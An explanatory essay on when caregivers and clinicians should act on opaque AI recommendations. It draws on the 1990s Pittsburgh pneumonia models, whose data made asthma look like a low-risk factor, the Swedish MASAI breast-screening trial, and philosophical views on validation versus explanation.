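# When should a caregiver follow an AI recommendation they do not understand?

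## What it means to follow a recommendation one does not understand

Clinical decision support is software that uses facts about a patient to produce something meant to guide their care, such as a likely diagnosis, a risk score, a proposed treatment, or a number of hours of help at home. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) describes older programs as matching the patient against an existing store of medical knowledge. Newer programs apply a model trained on data from earlier patients, and the person at the bedside often cannot tell why the model produced a particular output.

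Suppose a hospital doctor is about to discharge a 74-year-old woman after a week's treatment for heart failure. She is breathing easily, the swelling in her legs has gone down, and she wants to be home by Saturday for her sister's visit. The software in the hospital's record system marks her as high risk and recommends two more nights on the ward, without giving reasons. The doctor knows the software did well in testing, but he has examined her and found nothing to explain the recommendation. Should he keep her in?

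"Caregiver" here means anyone who acts on a recommendation about another person's care, including nurses, home-care workers, care coordinators and relatives, who all face versions of the same question. Relatives are a large part of the group. KFF's *About 3 in 10 Adults Have Provided Unpaid Care to a Friend*, a survey of 25,873 US adults in May 2026, found that 29% had looked after a friend or family member without pay in the past year. Of those, 51% managed the person's medical care, including medication, and 30% made decisions about it, such as choosing a provider.

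### How widely caregivers use such advice

AI use among US doctors has roughly doubled in three years. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 38% in 2023. (The survey's headline figure of 81% includes people who were unsure which tools their practice offered.) Most of this use is unlike the discharge example. While 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Later in the year, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of physicians used AI every day, though Doximity, which ran the survey, is itself a vendor.

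Usage logs show how clinicians use AI more reliably than surveys do, at least for one product. OpenEvidence, a platform where a language model answers clinicians' medical questions, had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and another 14% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty, where they are least able to check an answer.

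Lay people do much the same. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34% of US adults had used a chatbot for health, 25% to find out what was causing symptoms and 22% for information about treatments. These figures measure chatbot use, so how often people acted on advice they could not understand can only be inferred.

### Where the opacity comes from

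A system is opaque, or a black box, to a caregiver who cannot follow how it gets from the patient's data to its output. The remedy depends on the cause, which may be that the system is too complex, that its owner keeps it secret, or that the caregiver lacks the training to read it.

The hardest obstacle to remove is complexity. A neural network may produce its output from millions of numerical weights. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) point out in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* that even such a program has, strictly speaking, a complete description, but one too unwieldy for a human to take in. Neither publishing the description nor offering a training course would help. A hospital can avoid the problem by buying an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to see how each input affects the output. Whether such models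 are less accurate is disputed. Amann and colleagues think they do perform worse for many uses, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom they cite, attributes the apparent gap to poor modelling. Alternatively, the hospital can keep the complex model and add a post hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the output. An example is a heat map that colours the parts of a scan that counted most. Such an explanation only approximates what the model did.

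Commercial secrecy can hide even a simple formula, such as a sum of eight numbers. A contract, a regulator or a court can end this kind of opacity by making the company disclose what it has.

When caregivers do not understand a recommendation because they lack training, teaching can solve the problem if there is time for it. A hospital can teach its nurses what a risk score contains, but it is less realistic to expect a man who looks after his mother in the evenings to learn this.

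Removing one of these obstacles can leave a caregiver facing another. If a company publishes the weights of its neural network, the model is no longer secret, but the doctor understands it no better. Blackman and Veerapen argue that a clinician with a black box can still compare the patient with the people in the training data to see whether similar patients were well represented. This check requires no insight into the model, but secrecy can prevent it, because the developer must disclose whose data it used.

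Understanding also comes in degrees. Amann and colleagues distinguish knowing how a system reaches its conclusions in general (which inputs matter most) from knowing which inputs drove one result. They observe that laboratory tests offer only the general kind, since doctors know the chemistry of a blood test but cannot explain an individual reading. A doctor who demands to know why the software flagged a particular patient is therefore asking for more than he gets from the lab. That may still be reasonable, because a lab result does not usually come with an instruction.

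### From prediction to action, and four strengths of "expected"

A prediction that a patient has a 30% chance of returning to hospital within a month is not enough to justify a recommendation to keep her in for two more nights. That also requires knowing at least how far the extra nights would lower her risk and what downsides they would have for her. Her risk might be 30% whichever day she leaves, in which case the recommendation is useless even though the prediction is correct.

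Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that deciding what to do requires premises about what the patient values, so statistical output alone cannot settle the matter, however accurate it is. A treatment might be very bad for one patient, for instance, because it would end an activity she cares about a great deal. Software that gives a recommendation still depends on a value judgment, because somebody chose the level of risk at which it displays "keep in" and applied that level to every patient, whatever their circumstances.

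The phrase "expected to follow" needs similar care, because it covers at least four different demands.

| Strength of the expectation | What it means for the doctor in the example | What would have to be true to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| He may follow | He does no wrong if he keeps the patient in because of the advice | Following is a reasonable risk for this patient |
| He should give the advice weight | He must count it as evidence, and can still discharge her | The output carries information he does not already have |
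| He should follow unless there is a reason not to | He keeps her in by default, and needs a reason he can state to discharge her | Following does better than doctors' own judgement where the two differ |
| He must follow, by order of his employer or by law | Discharging her breaks a rule, whatever his reasons | Holding everyone to the advice does better than allowing exceptions, and whoever imposes the rule has the authority to do so |

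Allowing a doctor to follow the advice, giving it weight, making it the default and requiring it each need a separate justification. If two extra nights in the hospital are harmless, the doctor may follow the advice even if it is no better than a guess, but a guess deserves no weight. Advice that deserves some weight may still be less informative than his own examination, in which case there is no reason to make it the default. People most easily overlook the difference between a default and a requirement. If the software is right in 60% of the cases where it and the doctors disagree, that supports following it by default. But doctors may be able to pick out some of the other 40% because they know things that are not in the record, such as that the patient's daughter is a cardiac nurse who lives next door, and a requirement would stop them from using that knowledge.

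An employer can order staff to follow advice that nobody has shown to be any good, so a duty to follow advice is not evidence that the advice is sound. A duty to use a tool also differs from a duty to obey it. Amann and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors might have to use certain systems to avoid a malpractice suit, which would oblige them to look at the recommendation but not to follow it. In practice, doctors who must use a tool may end up following it anyway, because people tend to accept automated advice even against available evidence, a tendency known as automation bias.

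### Why accuracy does not settle it

Three commitments are at stake when the doctor decides. Beneficence is the duty to act for the patient's good. Patient autonomy is the patient's right to decide about her own care, with information she can use. Accountability means that an identifiable person can give reasons for the decision afterwards and may have to answer for any harm that results.

Beneficence is a reason to use a system that is accurate but opaque. The bioethicist Alex John London, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, argues that any preference for a less accurate method, human or computational, puts patients' health at risk. If the software correctly identifies patients who will deteriorate at home, a doctor who ignores it because he is uncomfortable with opaque systems lets some of them come to harm.

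But now the woman asks why she has to stay. The doctor can tell her that the software is usually right, but he cannot tell her what about her heart, kidneys or age makes Saturday too early, so she has little to weigh against her reasons for going home. If a colleague asks him next week why he kept her in, he can say that the system advised it, but he cannot give a reason based on her condition. Beneficence gives him reason to follow the recommendation, but because he does not understand it, following it makes it harder for him to respect her autonomy and account for what he did.

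This conflict is more severe the more the doctor relies on the output. Blackman and Veerapen complain, with some justification, that many arguments against opaque systems assume that using one means relying on it alone. A doctor who gives the advice weight still has his examination, the blood results and the patient's account, all of which he can explain. The conflict gets worse the more strongly he is expected to follow the advice, and it is worst when he is required to.

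### The Validation View and the Explanation View

Holm sorts the positions in this debate into two.

According to the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using a black-box device's output in decisions if the device has passed validation by the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. Validation means testing how well a system performs on data or patients that its developers did not use to build it. The view treats validation as sufficient for justified use, but does not imply that using an unvalidated system is always wrong.

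According to the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using a black-box output only if she is offered a post hoc explanation that enables her to understand why the system produced it. This condition is necessary but need not be sufficient, so someone who holds the view can also demand validation.

The two views conflict over validated systems that come without an explanation. If such systems exist, the views cannot both be true, but they can both be false, as some positions in the literature imply. Amann and colleagues suggest, in discussing the law, that performance is enough only where no explanation is possible. On that position, validation is not always enough and explanation is not always necessary. Holm defends the Explanation View, but his argument rests on the ideal that doctor and patient decide together, and he grants that elsewhere a clinician may sometimes be justified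 in deferring to validated accuracy alone. That is hard to reconcile with his wording of the View, which has no exceptions.

Both Views also concern what a clinician is *justified in using*, which is permission, the weakest of the four strengths. Holm says that clinicians may be "justified and perhaps even obligated" to use validated output, but as premises in their reasoning, which is closer to giving it weight than to obeying it. Proving the Validation View would therefore not show that the doctor should keep the woman in hospital.

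Supporters of the Validation View compare AI with drugs. Doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades without knowing how they work, because trials showed that they did. The standard reply is that a drug's effect usually carries over from one hospital to the next, and a model's accuracy may not. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that identified high-risk patients very well from X-ray images but did badly elsewhere. It had picked up traces of the machine that Mount Sinai used for intensive-care patients. They take this as a reason for explanations, which would have exposed the error early. Blackman and Veerapen attribute such failures to faults in the model and its training data, which openness about development would reveal. Both seem right about this case, because the developers needed an explanation method and a doctor in another hospital needed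 proof that the model worked there.

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no movement towards one over time. Much current AI advice does not clearly meet the Validation View's condition. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that physicians ask AI tools millions of questions each week, while evaluators test those tools largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions. Spichak, a correspondent for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, found few independent evaluations and little real-world evidence on whether the tools improve patients' outcomes.

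### What "accurate" means for a single alert

Even a well-validated system can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 patients have the illness it is meant to detect.

- Sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom the system raises an alert. At 80%, it catches 40 of the 50 and misses 10.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the illness for whom it raises no alert. At 90%, it correctly passes over 855 of the 950 and raises 95 false alerts.
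- Positive predictive value, also known as precision, is the share of alerts that are correct. Here that is 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

A caregiver looking at an alert needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on how common the illness is as well as on the system. If a system gives 160 true alerts and 80 false ones on a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, 67% of its alerts are correct. Where only 10 in 1,000 are ill, the same system gives 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, so only about 7% are correct. A hospital therefore cannot use the figure from a study in which the illness was much more common.

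An alert that is right 30% of the time is still informative. If it raises a patient's chance of being ill from 5% to 30%, it deserves weight, but whether the caregiver should follow it depends on the action it recommends. Following it by default makes sense for a second look or a cheap blood test, but if it recommends an operation, seven in ten patients would have one unnecessarily.

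## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh used hospital records to try to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Their most accurate model was a neural network, but they decided not to use it on patients. One of their simpler models had learned to rate patients with asthma as lower risk, and they reasoned that the network must have learned the same pattern. The network was tiny by today's standards, but the case still matters because the network did well in tests and following its advice could have killed people.

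### The records and the models

A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia must either admit the patient or prescribe antibiotics to take at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much on average. But sending a seriously ill patient home can be fatal. The researchers wanted a model that would identify as many low-risk patients as possible with very few mistakes.

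Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 US hospitals in the late 1980s, about 11% of whom died in hospital. Each record gave 46 facts about the patient, including age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. They built eight models to predict these deaths, using 9,847 of the patients, and tested them on the other 4,352. One of the models was a neural network with about 600 weights.

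The team compared the models by counting deaths among the patients each one rated safest. Fewer than 1.5% of the safest 30% had died, whichever model was used. The error rates of all eight models stayed within one percentage point of each other, and the team calculated that it would take at least 27,000 cases to show a reliable difference between logistic regression, the standard statistical method, and any of the others.

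The network beat logistic regression by a wider margin on a second set of records, from 2,287 patients in the early 1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression. On the older records, the network was ahead by only about 0.02. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

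### The asthma rule

The team also tried a program that writes if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts low risk if a patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. The clinicians on the project wanted the death rate in the low-risk group to be no more than about 1%. One set of rules that met this target put 1,521 of the test patients (35%) in that group, and 15 of them had died. Its overall accuracy was 45%, half that of the most accurate set, because it rated most of the survivors as high risk.

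One rule the program produced was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors would find this absurd, but it was true of the patients in the records. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

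This account comes from 2015. Neither of the 1990s papers mentions the asthma rule, and Caruana, who had been on the original team, does not say how many asthma patients went to intensive care. The pattern is better supported, because his group found it again when they fitted a new model to the 14,199 records.

The team could have repaired the network's handling of asthma, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without those patients. They rejected the network because they could not find out what else was wrong with it. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got especially intensive treatment, for example, the network might have rated them as low enough risk to send home too. Cooper and colleagues had acknowledged in 1997 that a trained network is difficult to inspect or to correct with medical knowledge. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned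 that asthma lowers risk, but the error was a single negative coefficient, which they could set to zero or make positive.

### Why following a correct prediction would have been dangerous

The network's mistake was not an inaccurate estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of asthma patients go to intensive care, where 4% die, and that the other 20% go to an ordinary ward, where 14% die. The overall death rate for asthma patients is then

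80% × 4% + 20% × 14% = 6%.

A good model will therefore give a typical asthma patient a 6% risk, well below the 11% average. If the hospital sends home the patients with the lowest predicted risk, this makes her more likely to be sent home. But the 6% is based on asthma patients who were treated in hospital, most of them in intensive care. Her risk at home could be 20%, and the records could not show it, because nobody in them was treated at home.

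The model's number estimates how patients like this one do under the care that doctors normally give them. A doctor who is thinking of sending the patient home needs to know how she would do there. The two risks can be close for an otherwise healthy 22-year-old, who would probably recover anywhere. They differ when a patient's risk is low *because* of treatment she would lose if the doctor followed the recommendation.

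Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that their approach assumed that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues listed the same assumption, which failed for asthma patients, as a limitation.

Testing the network on patients it had not seen could not expose the problem. Those patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same kind of care, so the network would have predicted their deaths correctly. More records of the same kind would only have made the 6% figure more precise.

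Including people treated at home in the records helps only partly. The second data set had 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home, and the researchers counted certain intensive-care admissions, such as those for respiratory failure, as bad outcomes even if the patient survived. That should make the model less likely to rate a patient as low risk because intensive care saved them. But doctors had presumably kept the sicker patients in hospital, so the people at home did well partly because they were less ill. The best network also used the place of treatment only as an extra thing to predict during training, and its risk estimates still described patients under the care their doctors had chosen.

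### How much accuracy a readable model costs now

The Pittsburgh team chose logistic regression, giving up some accuracy for a model they could read. Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records to see whether a readable model still had to be less accurate.

Their model gives each fact about the patient its own graph, which shows how much each value adds to or subtracts from a risk score. Ten more graphs cover pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. The model adds up the scores and converts the total into a probability. For example, a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point raises a 10% risk of death to about 23%. Because the graphs are separate, a doctor who sees that the asthma graph wrongly lowers the risk score can redraw or delete it without changing the others.

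They also tested the method on a much larger problem, predicting which of some 100,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These are the AUC scores:

| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| One graph per fact | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| One graph per fact, plus pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
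| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct earlier trees) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The comparison does not include a neural network. However, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes the new model as equal to the best networks the researchers had trained on the pneumonia data years before, so the accuracy gap has closed for this problem. In the second problem, the model is "readable" only in a limited sense, because it has more than 4,000 terms and nobody will study them all. The researchers instead looked at the few terms that mattered most for a given patient.

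Researchers disagree about whether the gap has closed more generally. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) notes that developers often do lose accuracy when they simplify a model, and that in 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA called the tension between accuracy and interpretability inherent. It also reports the opposing view of Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that the trade-off is a myth, particularly where the data consist of meaningful items such as age or blood pressure. Rudin and Joanna Radin cite studies in which even image-recognition models kept nearly all their accuracy when constrained to be easier to interpret. Hackstadt's *Beyond Explainability* (March 2026) describes the gap in clinical settings as small or non-existent, depending on the study, but gives no figures. The evidence for Rudin's view is good for risk scores built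 from a table of patient data but weaker for scans, and none of these comparisons covers the language models that clinicians now consult.

### The case for requiring models that people can read

Rudin concludes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless its developer has shown that no interpretable model can match its accuracy. She would not accept a post hoc explanation as a substitute.

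Part of her argument is that people can improve a model more easily when they can read it. They notice something odd, correct the data and build a better version, and over time this can matter more than a small initial lead in accuracy. For example, the pneumonia model's graph for heart rate had a strange shape, and Caruana's group found that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. The company that compiled the records had entered normal values as zero, as it did for missing ones. The 1997 paper had mentioned this practice in a note under a table, but nobody noticed its effect on the model until they saw the graph.

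Hatherley and colleagues argue that, even if the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is real, accuracy benefits patients only through what clinicians do with a model's output. Experts tend to reject an algorithm's advice, especially when they find it opaque or have seen it make a mistake. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore. London had called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", and Hatherley and colleagues reply that a blanket preference for accuracy may be one too.

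This is a good argument against choosing a system on accuracy alone, but it supports interpretability less than the title of their paper suggests. If doctors ignore a black box that would have helped their patients, a hospital could give them a simpler model or persuade them to use the black box. Which would save more lives is an empirical question, and Hatherley and colleagues accept that the answer will often be uncertain in advance. They do not reject opaque systems altogether. A doctor's dislike of opaque advice also does not show that the advice is bad. Their argument lacks an example of a model whose opacity could have hidden a specific, lethal error, and the asthma case provides one.

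Caruana (2017) drew a stronger conclusion from this case in the slides for a keynote talk. In his view, even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, would not be safe to deploy until a human expert could understand and edit it.

### Would a trial have caught the error?

The obvious reply to Caruana is that the team could have tested how patients fared when doctors used the model, as well as how accurately it predicted. If those patients did worse than others, the team would know the model was unsafe without having to inspect it.

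Cooper and colleagues considered how to test the model in 1997. They ruled out assigning patients at random to home or hospital, because this would send home some severely ill patients whom any doctor would have admitted and who would have done better in hospital. They suggested instead assigning clinicians at random to work with or without the model's advice. The model would pass if clinicians who had the advice treated more patients at home and their patients did at least as well as the others.

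Such a trial could easily have missed the asthma problem. Suppose each group had 2,000 patients, 100 of them with asthma, and that doctors with the model sent half of their asthma patients home. Thirteen of the 100 would die instead of 6, using the invented figures above. Each group would have about 220 deaths in total, and chance alone often moves a total of that size by 14 or more. Seven extra deaths would not stand out unless somebody counted the asthma patients separately, and a modest benefit to the other patients could cancel them out. A trial could have detected the error only through patients' deaths, whereas the researchers found the asthma rule by reading it.

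People can miss errors even in a model they can read. The asthma rule was easy to catch because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia worse. The new model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer, possibly for the same reason, and the 1990s team had not recognised either problem despite having readable models. The model's risk estimate also jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or an accident of the data. They warn that their model still captures only correlations. A doctor who understands exactly how it calculates a patient's risk may therefore still not know what would happen if the patient went home.

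A trial can detect harm that nobody predicted, including harm from the way doctors use the advice. Of the two safeguards, only a trial measures how following the model affects patients. Reading the model is better for finding an error that affects a small group, and it can do so before anyone is hurt. The team was choosing a model to put into a clinical trial, so they had good reason to want one they could read first.

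A further problem with using a trial to justify a duty to follow the model is that doctors in the trial would have been free to ignore it, and many would surely have admitted a wheezing asthma patient whatever it recommended. Good results would then show that the model is safe when used by doctors who overrule it when it is obviously wrong, but not that it is safe to make doctors obey it.

None of this refutes the Validation View, which Holm ties to the standards for drugs and medical devices. In a drug trial, researchers give people the drug and observe what happens to them. The network had passed only a test of whether it could predict deaths among patients whose treatment it had not influenced. However accurate its predictions, that is not enough to justify a recommendation about treatment. If anything, a low predicted risk for an asthma patient was evidence for the care that such patients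 already received. If a hospital had ordered its doctors to follow the network because of its test results, they would have had to stop the treatment that had kept those patients alive.

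## Breast-screening AI tested in a randomised trial

Researchers in Sweden ran a randomised trial of an AI system that reads mammograms, the X-ray images in which radiologists look for early breast cancer. More than 100,000 women took part. The trial tested how patients fared when doctors used the system, which nobody had done for the pneumonia network. The system is a neural network, and its users cannot follow how it works. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, names breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit, so if trial results can ever justify acting on an opaque system, they should do so in breast screening.

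### How the radiologists used the score

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. Double reading takes a lot of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

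In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the software Transpara 1.7.0 scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.

- If the score was between 1 and 9, one radiologist read the images.
- If it was 10, two radiologists read them.
- For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. The radiologist read the images without the marks first and then with them.
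- The software flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The radiologists could see the score and made the final decision about whether to recall a woman. They could also take a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

The screening programme therefore relied on the software much more heavily to decide how many people read the images than to decide which women to recall. The score alone determined the number of readers. In the first analysis, 36,815 of 39,996 women (92%) had one reader instead of two because of a score that nobody could explain to them. For recall decisions, the score was only evidence, except that recall was the default for the flagged 1%. Radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 flagged women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.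 Recalling the other 301 as well would have increased total recalls by about a third.

The marks also made the system less opaque than it sounds, because a radiologist could examine the marked part of the breast and judge for herself. But about three-quarters of the women had scores of 1 to 7, for which the software gave only the score and no marks.

### The results

After the radiographer had taken the images, a computer randomly assigned each examination to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women did not. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read. The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial then if cancers found had dropped from the usual 5 per 1,000 women to 3.

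*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The table combines them with the results of the safety check.

| Measure | Women analysed | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 80,020 | 244 | 203 |
| Women recalled | 80,020 | 861 | 817 |
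| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 80,020 | 28.3% | 24.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 80,020 | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 105,915 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 105,915 | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 105,915 | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%. Finding more cancers does not by itself show that women benefit, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. If the software had led radiologists to miss dangerous cancers, many of them would have appeared as interval cancers.

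The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as "non-inferior", meaning not unacceptably worse, if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

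The 20% margin is a value judgement. An 18% increase would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women. A health service that adopts the procedure accepts this risk in return for nearly halving the reading work. Whether that is worthwhile is also a value judgement, though it may well be, particularly where women would otherwise wait a long time for results.

The rise in sensitivity also needs some care. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the detection rates for the whole trial as 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, so the calculation is

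6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% with AI, and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74% without.

Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and harmless cancers would raise the figure as much as dangerous ones. At the safety check, radiologists had found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without it. In situ cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue, and some never will. The final results are more reassuring, because sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones. The expert panel also thinks the additional cancers were mostly small invasive ones that women benefit from having treated early.

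### What the trial leaves open

Breast screening is meant to prevent deaths, and the researchers have not reported whether AI prevents any. If radiologists find more invasive cancers early without missing more of the others, it is reasonable to hope for a lower death rate, but that is still an inference.

The results also come from one reading unit in Malmö, with one make of mammography machine, one software version and 16 radiologists, 14 with more than five years' experience. Only those with more than two years' experience could read images alone. In Malmö the second radiologist sees the first one's opinion, whereas the German programme requires two independent readings, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. AI might compare less well with independent readers. The expert panel cites encouraging studies elsewhere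 in which detection rose by 17% and 18% with AI, but these were not randomised, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the increase.

The researchers tested the software only together with radiologists who could overrule it, so the results do not support removing the radiologist. Lång and colleagues warn that good results might lead radiologists to rely on the software too much over time, and a trial in which the software was new to everyone would not detect that.

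### London's case for results over reasons

Alex John London argued in 2019 that evidence of this kind matters more than an explanation. He observed that people expect experts to give reasons for their recommendations, and that experts in some fields can. A structural engineer can explain why an arch will carry a certain load, because engineers understand almost all the factors involved. Medical knowledge is much less complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

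A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the tissue around it, because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that it did not. London argues that careful testing would have spared women more harm than any amount of theory. He adds that doctors' own judgement is often opaque. An experienced doctor who adjusts treatment for an elderly patient with several illnesses may not be able to say what she based the change on, and her colleagues have no way to check it.

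London would have doctors use an accurate black box only for the task for which researchers have validated it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants trials that compare the system with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and regular checks afterwards. These conditions rule out using the pneumonia network to send people home, but a screening programme like the one in Malmö could meet them.

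London is right that patients can benefit from a system that nobody can explain, and MASAI is good evidence for this. The comparison between an opaque system and a poorly understood drug is weaker, because different things are unknown in the two cases. A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen points out that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which factors went into her decision. She cannot say what the drug does in the brain, but she can say that the patient has bipolar disorder and resembles the people in the trials. A woman who asks why just one radiologist read her mammogram can learn only that her score was below 10. She loses little by this because she has nothing to decide, but she would lose more if the software had recommended an operation.

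### When is a doctor justified in believing the output?

London's argument leaves open how much evidence is enough. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a more general account of what justifies believing an opaque system's output. They doubt that post hoc explanations can provide that justification. If a second program produces a heat map to explain the first, the doctor needs a reason to think the heat map is accurate, and the second program may be just as hard to inspect.

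Their alternative is computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. One of their examples is software that calculates chemotherapy doses. The doctor does not need to follow the calculation, but she does need evidence that the software is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

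- Verification and validation. Developers check the system's answers against known solutions and against data from the real world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers find out whether the results reflect real features of the problem or are a by-product of how somebody built the model.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. This covers the methods used in designing and running the system as well as its own record.
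- Expert knowledge. Specialists assess the system and its results.

Transpara has been well validated. In earlier studies of past mammograms, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, and in the trial's first analysis the figure was 85%. Transpara's developers used more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, which should make it more robust, but the trial involved only one type of machine.

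"Trustworthy most of the time" is harder to apply to a risk score than to a dose, because a doctor has to know what the score means before she can ask whether it is reliable. About 28% of the women whom the software flagged as the riskiest 1% turned out to have cancer. The flag is therefore usually wrong as a diagnosis but reliable as a sign of far above-average risk, since radiologists found cancer among these women about 45 times as often as in the AI group as a whole.

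Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about transparency. They present computational reliabilism as an account that does not require it, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a system is reliable. They would do better to drop the later claim, because the Malmö researchers obtained good evidence that their procedure was reliable without being able to interpret the network.

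More important for caregivers, Durán and Jongsma concede that reliable knowledge is necessary but not sufficient to justify acting. Suppose software correctly identifies an increased risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Doctors who believe the result can still disagree about what to do. Some would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill.

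This problem hardly arose for the individual radiologist in MASAI, because the researchers had already decided what each score would lead to. They could reasonably make that choice for everyone, because women who choose to attend screening presumably all want radiologists to find dangerous cancers without causing many false alarms. Parents and doctors may weigh the risks for a premature baby very differently, so a fixed rule would be harder to defend there, even if the software were equally reliable.

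### How far the comparison with drugs holds

The comparison with drugs works well for MASAI. The researchers assigned women at random, chose the main outcome and the margin in advance, and checked safety partway through, as they would have for a new drug. Monitoring after approval is also similar in principle, since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm from medical devices, including AI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that linked 6% of 950 AI devices to recalls, nearly half of which came within a year of clearance.

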